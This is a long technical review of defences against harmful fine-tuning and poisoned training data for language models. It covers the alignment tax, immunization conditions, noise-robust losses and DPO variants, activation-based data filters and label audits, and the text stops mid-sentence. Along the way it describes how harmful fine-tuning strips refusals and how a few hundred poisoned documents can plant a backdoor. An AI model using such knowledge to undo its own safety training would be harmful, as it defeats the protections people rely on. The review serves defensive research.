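People usually discuss competitiveness in terms of an "alignment tax". *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This cost can include developers' time, computing and lost performance as well as money. If there is no tax, developers have no reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the maximum, aligning the system makes it useless. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with popularizing the term.

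For lost ability, the tax is a subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests $D_{\text{eval}}$, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. A drop from 70 to 67 is a tax of three points. For a defence that acts during a customer's fine-tuning, a fairer baseline is the same fine-tuning without the defence, since fine-tuning can change the score by itself.

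In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested measuring a safer model's lost performance by the extra compute needed to recover it. If the model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original, it uses twice the compute, a tax of 100%. If it needs three extra answers on 10% of tasks, the average tax is 30%. (The essay gives 40%, apparently counting the first answer as extra.) Leike separates this performance tax from the cost of development and the delay before release. Kokotajlo (2020) had drawn nearly the same distinction between performance, cost and date in *Three kinds of competitiveness*.

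A defence against bad training data can lower the model's general ability. It can also block useful learning by treating unfamiliar but correct answers as harmful. A test of general knowledge given before fine-tuning would miss the second problem. Some defences also need clean data, such as a trusted set of refusals, which people have to write or check.

Extra computing matters more when the developer has to repeat it. Changing the model before release happens once, whereas a safer fine-tuning algorithm adds computing for every file a customer uploads. Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing its base model, GPT-3. He thought most of that cost would be the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. A cost that stays fixed as models grow easily passes Christiano's test.

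### Four conditions for resisting harmful fine-tuning

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions for a successful defence, mainly for cases where the attacker controls the fine-tuning. The authors call a model that meets these conditions "immunized".

The condition they call resistance limits how harmful the model can become during the attack:

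$$f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi$$

Here $M^*_t$ is the defended model after $t$ steps of harmful training, $f$ is a measure of harmfulness, and $\phi$ is the highest level the defender will accept. Resistance is strong if the inequality holds however long the attacker trains, and weak if the model's harmfulness eventually exceeds $\phi$. With weak resistance, the defender aims to make the attack too long and expensive to be worthwhile.

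Stability requires the defended model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as the original. Rosati and colleagues add that the defence should not make the model easier to attack through the prompt. Generalisation requires protection against harmful examples the defender did not have. In the easier version, these are new examples of the same kind, such as more toxic text. In the harder version, they come from another domain. For example, a defence built on toxic text has to resist training on answers to dangerous questions.

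Trainability requires the defended model to learn harmless tasks about as well as the original, in a similar number of steps. Rosati and colleagues call this condition optional, because a model that cannot learn harmless tasks is still protected from harmful ones. But they warn that without trainability, people who want to fine-tune the model for good reasons would have a motive to undo the defence. Trainability is effectively essential for a company selling a fine-tuning service, because its customers pay for a model that learns from their data.

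A small demonstration in the paper shows why resistance alone is not enough. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse harmful questions while also raising its loss on harmful answers. After an attack of 75 steps of harmful fine-tuning, GPT-4 rated the model's answers 1.22 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model's score before any attack. The defence also preserved the model's loss on ordinary English text.

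However, the defended model could not learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured records. Its answers to harmful questions had also become strings of unconnected words. The judge correctly scored these answers as harmless, but they were harmless only because the model could no longer write. A model that cannot learn anything will pass any test of resistance, and it can also pass a test of stability if researchers check its abilities only before further training. Rosati and colleagues present the experiment to illustrate how to apply their conditions, and say it is too small to establish even weak resistance.

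Later work has kept these distinctions. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports separate scores for resistance, general ability and learning on harmless datasets. Its method provides weak resistance, slowing harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and stronger protection comes with worse overall performance. Generalisation also remains difficult. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that four defences, tested mostly on image models, lost much of their protection when the attacker changed the data, training method or starting point.

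### What one funder asked for

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for alternatives to adversarial training, which means attacking a model and then training it to respond well to those attacks. Open Philanthropy wrote in its *TAIS RFP* (2025) that, for language models, the technique "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities". In the terms above, it fails on generalisation and carries a performance tax. The RFP gives no measurements for this judgement, which is best read as the funder's summary of the field at the time.

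To be eligible, a proposal had to improve the worst-case behaviour of a single model. Adding filters or monitors around an unchanged model, for example to block harmful answers after it has written them, did not qualify, because the monitors will have defects too, and people or the model itself may find ways past them. Removing harmful examples before training seems compatible with this rule, since it changes what the model learns.

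Open Philanthropy also preferred, but did not require, methods that do not search for prompts that break the model, because finding every such prompt, or even every class of them, may eventually become infeasible. One promising alternative it named was to search the model's internal activations, which could reveal bad behaviour without finding a prompt that causes it. This search must be broad enough to catch dangerous activations without including ones that no realistic prompt would produce. One of the guide's example projects was to test how well the existing alternatives generalise to new classes of attack.

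### An invented comparison

Suppose a company fine-tunes the same model on the same customer file in three ways. All the figures here are invented.

| Training | Attack success rate | Task accuracy | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80% | 90% | 1.0 |
| Method A | 5% | 82% | 1.5 |
| Method B | 20% | 89% | 1.1 |

If the company will accept a loss of at most two points of accuracy, it has to choose B. If it will accept ten points, both methods qualify and A is better, since it lets through a quarter as many harmful answers as B. A limit of 20% on extra training cost would rule out A, however much accuracy the company was willing to lose.

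Method A lowers attack success by 15 points more than method B, but it also lowers accuracy by seven points more. A is the better choice only if the company values a reduction of about 2.1 points in attack success more than a point of accuracy. The company can't determine this from the table, and the answer should differ between a model that sorts complaints and one that answers questions about chemistry.

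Many defences can also be applied more or less strongly, so a single row may be misleading. If weakening A until its accuracy reached 89% raised its attack success rate to 35%, B would be better at that accuracy, and the original comparison would mostly reflect how strongly the researchers had applied each method. A fair test varies the strength of both and compares them at equal accuracy and cost.

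### How much cost would developers accept?

Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He acknowledged that the products differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence.

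Christiano reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If safe systems are less efficient, whoever accepts the most risk will build the most efficient systems, and preventing this requires coordination between companies and eventually countries. He expected society to sacrifice some efficiency for alignment, but wanted researchers to keep the loss small because every increase makes coordination harder. He argued that nobody has shown that a method with almost no loss is impossible, and that if it is, understanding exactly why would be useful.

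One reason to expect more tolerance is that safety training can make a model more valuable, giving a negative tax. In one comparison that Leike cites, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, that preference came largely from better instruction-following, and Leike notes that it does not account for the value lost when a model refuses legitimate requests. A defence against harmful fine-tuning gives honest customers no such obvious benefit.

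The acceptable cost also depends on what the model is for. Leike thought a tax of ten or even a hundred times the original cost could be tolerable for AI systems doing alignment research, which do not have to win customers. If that research would otherwise cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% raises its share to only 11%. In other circumstances, delay could matter more than money. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first project to reach a certain performance level gains a decisive advantage, so a system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late.

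These arguments all date from early 2023 or before, and none includes data on how large a tax developers accept. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) still treats a low tax as a condition for adoption, and it counts the difficulty of adding a method to an existing training process as part of the tax. For fine-tuning services, it also matters who bears the tax. The provider pays for extra computing and can spread that cost over many users, but a customer who loses eight points of accuracy can take the same file to a competitor.

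## Loss functions that give unlikely answers less weight

Changing the loss function is one of the easiest defences for a company that runs a fine-tuning service to add, since it leaves the network as it is and needs almost no extra computing. Cross-entropy produces the largest updates for the training tokens that the model considers least likely. Other losses make those updates smaller, so a single wrong answer changes the model less. They offer no protection once an attacker has downloaded the weights.

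### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, replaced $-\log p$ with

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy. At $q = 1$ it is $1 - p$, which is proportional to the mean absolute error. The derivative of $L_q$ with respect to $p$ is $-p^{q-1}$, and $p$ changes at a rate of $p(1-p)$ as the target's logit rises. Multiplying the two gives a push on the target's logit of

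$$p^{q-1} \cdot p(1-p) = p^q(1-p)$$

This is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$, which is close to 1 for likely tokens and close to 0 for unlikely ones.

| Probability of the target | Cross-entropy | $q = 0.7$ | $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With $q = 0.7$, the value Zhang and Sabuncu used in most of their experiments, the push on a token's logit is about an eighth as large when the token has probability 0.01 as when it has probability 0.5. Under cross-entropy, it is about twice as large. At $q = 1$ the push is $p(1-p)$, the same as the average push that reinforcement learning gives to an answer with a reward of 1.

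In the earlier example of a safety-trained model, the probability of a compliant opening token rose from 1% to 53% in three updates. With $q = 0.7$, the same calculation gives only 1.1% after one update, and reaching 50% takes roughly 20 updates. The upward push on the token grows as it becomes more likely, peaking at a probability of about 41%. If every answer to dangerous requests is harmful, the model therefore still learns to comply, only more slowly.

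The loss helps more when good answers compete with the bad ones. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, refusing and complying, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples comply. The pushes balance when the odds of refusing are

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the odds are 9 to 1 under cross-entropy and about 1,500 to 1 with $q = 0.7$. But the exponent amplifies whichever answer is more common, so if 60% of the examples comply, the model ends up complying 79% of the time.

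Zhang and Sabuncu tested the loss on photographs. With 40% of the labels replaced at random, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.9% to 87.1%, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 48.2% to 61.8%. It did worse than cross-entropy when the errors followed a pattern. When Zhang and Sabuncu relabelled 40% of the images in certain classes as a similar class, such as trucks as cars, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.7%, compared with 80.1% for cross-entropy. They suspect that the network became confident in the wrong labels because the classes looked alike. Harmful completions are consistent with one another, so they resemble patterned errors more than random ones.

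Because a completion has many tokens, unlike a photograph with one label, the formula could use the probability of the whole completion or of each token. If $p$ is the probability of a whole 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5, then $p^{0.7}$ is below $10^{-21}$ and the model learns almost nothing. The loss therefore has to be applied to each token separately. This protects the opening of a refusal, because the first tokens of a harmful answer are the least likely, but later tokens are more probable and still affect training substantially.

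In *Instance-adaptive training with noise-robust losses against noisy labels*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to text classification tasks such as recognising paraphrases. They trained a second network to predict how reliable each label was and set the strength of the loss for each example accordingly. This suits errors that depend on the input, as harmful completions do. They found losses of this type effective, especially at high noise rates, but their models chose among fixed labels rather than generating text.

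### Dropping the least likely examples

A stricter approach ignores the most unlikely examples. Zhang and Sabuncu also tested a truncated version of their loss, which is constant, and so has zero gradient, whenever $p$ is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it reached 82.3% on the patterned CIFAR-10 errors, slightly better than cross-entropy. Applied to text token by token, that threshold would discard much ordinary writing, because there are often several reasonable next words and none has a probability above 0.5.

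*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) drops whole examples instead, to keep headline-writing models from inventing facts. In a sample of 300 headlines from a standard dataset, 35% contained information, such as the day of the week, that was missing from the text the model would see. An ordinary model had an average loss of 34.3 on those headlines and 20.5 on the others. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained invented facts.

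The method first trains the model on all examples with ordinary cross-entropy. It then uses the last 10,000 examples to estimate the loss threshold that separates the share $c$ with the highest loss from the rest, and skips every example above that threshold. The resulting summaries were more factually accurate than those from the other methods tested, and as accurate as the human-written headlines.

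Truncation starts only after a period of ordinary training because a new model's losses are uninformative, and truncating too early drops valid examples. With harmful data, this delay would be a mistake because a few updates can undo most of a model's refusals before truncation begins. A safety-trained model might not need the delay, since it already assigns a low probability to complying with harmful requests.

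Choosing $c$ is also difficult. If $c$ is 10% and 30% of the examples are harmful, at least two thirds of the harmful ones stay in. If all the examples are good, the method throws away a tenth of them, most likely the ones the model could have learned the most from.

### Correcting for a known noise rate

If the developer knows how often labels are wrong, the loss can take this into account. Suppose there are two labels and a share $\varepsilon$ of them are flipped. A model that gives the label in the data a probability $p$ of being correct should expect to see that label with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. The corrected loss is

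$$L = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the model can assign the correct label a probability of 1 and still fit data in which a fifth of the labels are wrong. Under plain cross-entropy, it would have to lower that probability to 0.8 to fit the same data.

The push on the label's logit is now $(1-2\varepsilon)\,p(1-p)$ divided by the expression in brackets. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the push is 0.03 when $p = 0.01$ and 0.30 when $p = 0.5$, almost the same as under generalised cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$. A known chance of label error is one justification for giving unlikely labels less weight.

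With more than two labels, the developer needs a table of how often each correct label turns into each wrong one. Zhang and Sabuncu compared correction using the true table with correction using an estimated one. On CIFAR-100, with 40% of the labels moved to a neighbouring class, accuracy was 70.8% with the true table and 34.4% with the estimate. Plain cross-entropy, which makes no correction, reached 42.7%, so correcting with the estimated table was worse than not correcting. They also note that a network able to memorise its training set can fit every wrong label despite the correction.

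For completions, nobody could write a table of how often each possible refusal turns into each possible harmful answer. Preference data avoid this problem because two answers can be ranked in only two orders.

### Robust DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the corresponding amount for the rejected one. DPO takes $u = \sigma(\beta h)$ as the model's probability that the stated order is right, where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. It minimises $-\log u$. The push towards the stated order is proportional to $1 - u$, so a pair whose labels were swapped gets the largest push when the model is most certain that the order is wrong.

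Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, below one half, are flipped at random. They replace the DPO loss with

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{stated}} - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

where $L_{\text{stated}}$ is the DPO loss on the order in the data and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ is the loss on the opposite order. Averaged over the random flips, the loss on the wrong order cancels out. The loss on the true order is left with a factor of $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon$, which the denominator removes. The average is therefore exactly the loss the model would have had on clean data.

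With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the formula is $(0.8\,L_{\text{stated}} - 0.2\,L_{\text{reversed}})/0.6$. Suppose the model is already 90% sure of the true order. The pushes towards that order, leaving out the common factor $\beta$, are:

| | Correctly labelled pair | Flipped pair | Average with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPO | 0.43 | −1.23 | 0.10 |

When some preference pairs are flipped, ordinary DPO would make the model less sure of the right answer. Robust DPO produces the same average update as clean data, but does so by enlarging the update from every pair, including the flipped ones. Unlike generalised cross-entropy, it does not limit the effect of one bad example. It also relies on correct pairs outnumbering flipped ones among similar prompts, so it would fail if the labels in one category were consistently wrong.

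Under the paper's assumptions, the correction also requires roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data, or 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the preferences. The model trained with robust DPO earned an average reward of 0.99 from a sentiment classifier, as high as with DPO on clean data, while DPO on the noisy data earned 0.88. In a separate test with Llama-2-7B and an assumed flip rate of 10%, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO. Because the flip rate is unknown in practice, they suggest choosing it by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on data left out of training.

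### Hölder-DPO and influence that falls to zero

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that a robust method should ignore the worst errors altogether. They use the statistical term "redescending" for a loss under which a flipped pair's influence on the trained model shrinks to zero as the pair becomes more extreme. Under DPO, the influence levels off at a constant instead. They prove that robust DPO and three other variants are not redescending either.

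Hölder-DPO multiplies a flipped pair's influence by $u^\gamma$, where $u$ is the probability the model gives the pair's stated order and $\gamma$ is usually 2. If that probability is 0.1, the pair has a weight of 0.9 under DPO and 0.009 under Hölder-DPO. At a probability of 0.5, the weights are 0.5 and 0.125. The Hölder-DPO weight has the same form as $p^q(1-p)$, but it uses the probability of the order of two answers instead of the probability of a single token.

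Strictly, the influence calculation applies only to small amounts of noise in clean data. To handle heavier noise, the paper assumes that a model trained on clean data would give almost no probability to the flipped pairs. This is reasonable for random flips, but much less so for raters who consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, because the model may give their mistakes substantial probability.

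In tests with up to 40% of preferences flipped at random, Hölder-DPO outperformed the alternatives on film reviews and on dialogue. For the two largest models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in a multilingual dataset. At 40% noise, the models trained with Hölder-DPO won 63.1% and 64.7% of the comparisons, while those trained with DPO won 58.0% and 60.2%. Robust DPO, which had an advantage in the earlier experiments, did slightly worse than DPO on both models.

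Hölder-DPO can also estimate how much of a dataset is wrong and pick out the suspect pairs, but the estimate depends on $\gamma$. With 40% of the film-review preferences flipped, the estimate was 24% at $\gamma = 2$ and 41% at $\gamma = 6$. On one of the dialogue datasets, it was nearly perfect at $\gamma = 2$.

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, a widely used set of human preferences, without adding noise. They estimated that about 25% of the pairs were mislabelled, in line with earlier studies. Many of the suspect pairs came from prompts that a model should refuse, and in those pairs both answers often provided information. Neither answer in such a pair should be preferred, so swapping them cannot teach the model to refuse. Deleting the suspect pairs and running ordinary DPO on the rest worked better than running Hölder-DPO on the full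 dataset.

Errors made before the preference stage are another problem. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, one of the variants that Fujisawa and colleagues compared. It also reports an experiment that added low-quality answers to the ordinary fine-tuning that precedes DPO. The final model earned lower rewards at moderate distances from its starting point, even though the preference data were unchanged.

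### How much preference noise ordinary losses tolerate

A special loss may be unnecessary if the good and bad answers are easy to tell apart. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed how often a model trained for a limited number of steps on noisy preferences misjudges new pairs. When the network represents good and bad answers very differently and there is enough data, the error stays near zero until the noise rate $\varepsilon$ approaches one half. When the representations overlap, accuracy falls at much lower noise rates. The data needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the same factor as for robust DPO.

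In one test, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences about two traits, flipping up to half of the labels. As more labels were flipped, accuracy fell sooner for "desire to remove safety precautions" than for "willingness to make acausal trades", a concept from decision theory. The model's representations of the two sides were about three and a half times as far apart for the second trait. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both traits better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model did worse on both measures. The experiment shows that the same noise rate can be harmless for one behaviour and damaging for another, but two traits are too few to show that safety preferences are especially fragile.

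The theory covers random flips and uncertain judgements. Im and Li expect the error to increase if someone chooses which labels to corrupt, and they did not test any of the noise-robust losses.

### Reinforcing the model's own predictions

A different kind of loss uses what the model already knows to resist bad labels. The bootstrapping loss, which Jin and colleagues include in their comparison, has a simple version:

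$$L = -b \log p_y - (1-b) \log \max_k p_k$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the label $y$, and the second raises the probability of whichever token the model currently ranks highest. With $b = 0.5$, a compliant token at 1% gets an upward push of 0.49, and the refusal token at 95% gets a downward push of 0.45. Under cross-entropy alone, the pushes would be 0.99 and 0.95. The compliant token keeps rising until the two are about even. If it overtakes the refusal, the second term starts to reinforce compliance.

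*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used a closely related confidence loss when small models from the GPT-4 family supervised larger ones, called students. The researchers measured how much of the gap the student closed between its weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model 90%, a student at 75% has recovered half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery over 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it.

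The improvement came mainly from the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In ordinary training with a large gap between student and supervisor, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Using correct labels to choose the best stopping point raised recovery by 15 percentage points under ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. This suggests the loss had already prevented most of the overfitting.

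Later theoretical work supports the emphasis on overfitting. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the strong model's errors that depend on the weak model's quality and the training objective. It concludes that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the strong model should not train on the weak model's labels for too long.

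The starting model matters even more for safety. A safety-trained model would mostly reinforce its own refusals, at least at first, while a base model without safety training would also reinforce some harmful answers.

### Random errors and harmful completions

The evidence for these losses comes mostly from tasks where the wrong answers were not dangerous:

| Loss | Tested on | Errors in the data |
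|---|---|---|
| Generalised cross-entropy | Photographs; text classification | Artificial label errors; mistakes by automatic labelling |
| Loss truncation | News headlines | Invented facts |
| Loss correction | Photographs | Artificial label errors |
| Robust DPO | Film reviews; dialogue | Random flips in the reviews |
| Hölder-DPO | Film reviews; dialogue | Random flips; existing errors in human ratings |
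| Confidence loss | Language tasks | Mistakes by a weaker model |

None of these experiments measured attack success rate after fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmful completions. The Hölder-DPO experiment on the helpful-harmless dataset comes closest, because some of the pairs it flagged contained two answers to a request the model should have refused. But GPT-4 judged which answers were better overall, so a higher win rate does not show that the model refused dangerous requests more often.

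### Unlikely answers that are merely new

The main objection to giving unlikely answers less weight is that people fine-tune a model to teach it answers it assigns low probability. A customer's file may contain product names, internal codes or medical facts that were not in the model's training data. With $q = 0.7$, the gradient from a correct token at a probability of 0.01 is 25 times smaller than under cross-entropy, the same reduction as for a harmful token at that probability. Training for longer or with a larger learning rate would teach the model the new facts, but it would also teach it the harmful answers.

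The image experiments show how large this drawback can be. On clean CIFAR-10 data, Zhang and Sabuncu found that larger values of $q$ slowed learning and lowered final accuracy. On clean CIFAR-100 data, mean absolute error reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the training set, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. Setting $q$ to 0.7 is a compromise for networks that choose among at most 100 labels, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and many correct ones start with a very low probability.

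A better filter would need information besides the target's probability, such as how the model spreads the rest of the probability over other answers. Diao and colleagues used this spread to exclude targets that conflict with a confident prediction from the loss. A model that has never seen a product code may spread its probability over many guesses, whereas a model that firmly refuses puts nearly all of it on the refusal. When the model is confidently wrong about a fact, the spread can't distinguish a correction from an attack.

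Harmful answers can also be likely. Insecure code is mostly ordinary code, and pre-training data probably includes plenty of it, so most of its tokens would keep nearly their full weight under generalised cross-entropy. The same is probably true of subtly wrong health advice written in the same style as good advice.

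## Finding harmful examples and limiting their influence during fine-tuning

The probability a model assigns to a training answer is not enough to distinguish a harmful answer from a correct but unfamiliar one, so a developer needs other evidence, such as the rest of the dataset or a trusted set of refusals. The developer can then remove or repair suspect examples before training, give them less weight during training, or limit how far an update can move the model away from refusing. These methods, like changes to the loss, work only if the developer controls the fine-tuning.

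### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset has a million examples, of which 1% are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful examples and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It removes 9,500 harmful examples and leaves 500. It also discards 19,800 good examples, about two thirds of everything it removes.

Reducing the harmful share from 1% to 0.05% may not make the data safe, because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. This filter would have to catch more than 97.5% of the original 10,000 harmful examples to leave fewer than 250, and 99.9% to leave only ten.

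A second filter with the same accuracy would probably leave more than 25 harmful examples. It would leave 25 if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, but a harmful answer written like an ordinary one would probably get past both.

The 2% of good examples flagged by mistake will be concentrated among those that resemble dangerous requests, such as questions about medicines, household chemicals and computer security. If the data contained 40,000 examples of this kind and they drew half the false alarms, a customer in one of those fields would lose a quarter of the relevant data.

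### Looking for harm in the model's activations

Choi and colleagues built a filter called SAFT (Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning) that needs very few labels. It takes an embedding $z_i$ of each example, a list of numbers read from the model's internal activations, and subtracts the average embedding $\mu$. It then finds the direction $v_1$ along which the embeddings vary most, known as the leading singular vector, and scores each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

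$$s_i = \langle z_i - \mu, v_1 \rangle^2$$

SAFT removes every example whose score exceeds a threshold chosen using 100 labelled examples. The researchers also tried averaging the score over several directions, but a single direction separated harmful from benign examples best.

The score relies on harmful examples being unusual. Suppose all benign embeddings are at one point and all harmful ones are at another, a distance $d$ away. If a share $\lambda$ of the examples is harmful, a harmful example scores $(1-\lambda)^2 d^2$ and a benign one scores $\lambda^2 d^2$. At $\lambda = 0.3$ these are $0.49d^2$ and $0.09d^2$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the two scores are equal, and above that the filter would remove the benign examples.

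A very low share of harmful examples is also a problem. In this simplified picture, the harmful examples create a variance of $\lambda(1-\lambda)d^2$ along the line between the two points, which is 21 times smaller at 1% harmful data than at 30%. At 1%, the leading direction might instead separate two subjects or two languages. Choi and colleagues tested shares from 10% to 30%, where neither problem is severe.

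Even there, SAFT was not an accurate detector. With 30% harmful data, it caught 59% of the harmful examples, and 54% of the examples it flagged were harmful. In a file of 3,000 examples, it would remove about 530 harmful examples and 450 good ones. About 370 of the roughly 2,000 remaining examples would be harmful, so the harmful share would fall only from 30% to 18%.

The fine-tuned Llama-2 model improved more than that would suggest. SAFT lowered the share of its answers that a classifier judged harmful from 40.9% to 29.6%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on data with 15% harmful examples gave 37.3%. Some of the improvement came from training on less data, since removing the same number of examples at random lowered the figure to 37.5%. SAFT also did slightly better than removing every example labelled harmful, which gave 32.0%. Choi and colleagues suggest that SAFT also removes some examples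 labelled benign that weaken safety.

SAFT's filter did not make the model's answers to benign questions less similar to the reference answers. It reduced harm in all 14 categories the researchers examined, by almost half for terrorism and organised crime, with the smallest reduction for privacy violations. Lowering the threshold until SAFT discarded more than half the data reduced judged harmfulness to 26.3%.

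Asking the language model whether each example was harmful worked worse than selecting examples at random. Vicuna-7B, a second model in the study, flagged so much of the dataset as harmful that fine-tuning on the rest had little point. A model's activations can apparently contain better information about harm than its answers do, at least for models of this size and age.

### Errors in the safety labels

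Researchers need labels to test any filter, and those labels contain errors too. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) audited 11 safety datasets built from public collections of comments and conversations. Checking them by hand would be expensive, since collecting ten human judgements per comment for one collection of about two million comments cost roughly two million dollars.

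Their program turns each text into an embedding and compares its label with those of its nearest neighbours. It uses the rate of disagreement between neighbours to estimate how often labels are wrong, and uses that estimate to choose which labels to flag. On average it found errors in 6.16% of the labels, ranging from 2.22% for obscene comments to 15.11% for a set of conversations from Anthropic. The average is an estimate because people did not check all the flagged labels.

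Much of the labelling error in the Anthropic set came from how the researchers converted it. The original data recorded which of two conversations was less harmful, and the conversion labelled that one harmless and the other harmful. When both were harmful, the less harmful one was wrongly labelled harmless. A small classifier trained on the converted labels scored 49.7%, no better than chance, and 68.8% when the researchers trained and tested it on the corrected labels.

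The audit also corrected 7% of the labels in BeaverTails, the dataset Choi and colleagues used, and estimated that about 11% of its unsafe conversations were labelled "safe". The estimate supports their explanation for why removing everything labelled harmful did not do better.

Comparing neighbours works well for scattered mistakes, but not when an entire group of similar examples has the wrong label. If annotators approve every harmful answer to one kind of request, the neighbours all have the same label, so the program detects no errors.

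### Replacing wrong answers

Removing an example also discards a prompt that could be useful with a better answer. *RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair such examples using the model itself. The model answers each question directly, then again after several rounds of reasoning and checking. A checker compares both answers with the one in the dataset and marks the example as suspect if they disagree.

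For each suspect example, the method finds similar examples that passed the check and gives them to the model as context for another attempt. A reviewing step combines this attempt with the earlier reasoned answer to produce a new label. The method then trains on the examples that passed and the half of the relabelled examples in which the model was most confident.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the answers were wrong. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the model scored 65.3% without fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 59.5%, 47.5% and 37.3% respectively, while RobustFT raised it to 68.2%, 68.0% and 67.6%. On biomedical questions, the model scored 72.0% without fine-tuning and 75.0% after RobustFT with 70% of the training answers wrong.

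RobustFT prevents a great deal of damage but teaches the model only a little, which makes sense when most of the corrected answers come from the model itself. If a customer's file contains product codes the model has never seen, the model's guesses won't match any of them. RobustFT could then treat the correct codes as noise and replace them with the guesses.

Harmful completions might suit this approach better. A safety-trained model would refuse most dangerous requests, so relabelling would turn a harmful example into a useful safety example. However, Luo and colleagues tested only wrong answers to ordinary questions. Generating several answers for every example in a million-example file would also take a lot of compute.

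### Correcting preference pairs

For preference data, a flipped pair has an obvious repair, which is to swap the two answers back. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, introduced PerpCorrect, which looks for flipped pairs using perplexity. The log of a text's perplexity is the model's average loss per token, so a text that the model finds unlikely has a high perplexity. For a prompt $x$, the method calculates

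$$D = \log \text{PPL}(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - \log \text{PPL}(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

A model that has learned people's preferences should usually assign a higher probability to the better answer. A large positive $D$ therefore suggests that the labels are swapped.

Kong and colleagues first train a separate copy of the model on about 50 pairs known to be correct, because an unaligned model's values of $D$ for correct and flipped pairs overlap almost entirely. After this training, the values form two overlapping bell curves, centred on $-m$ for correct pairs and $+m$ for flipped ones. The method then adds the pairs with the most extreme values to the training set, swapping those that look flipped, and repeats the process to push the curves further apart.

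The threshold is the point where the two curves cross. If both have standard deviation $s$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is flipped, that point is

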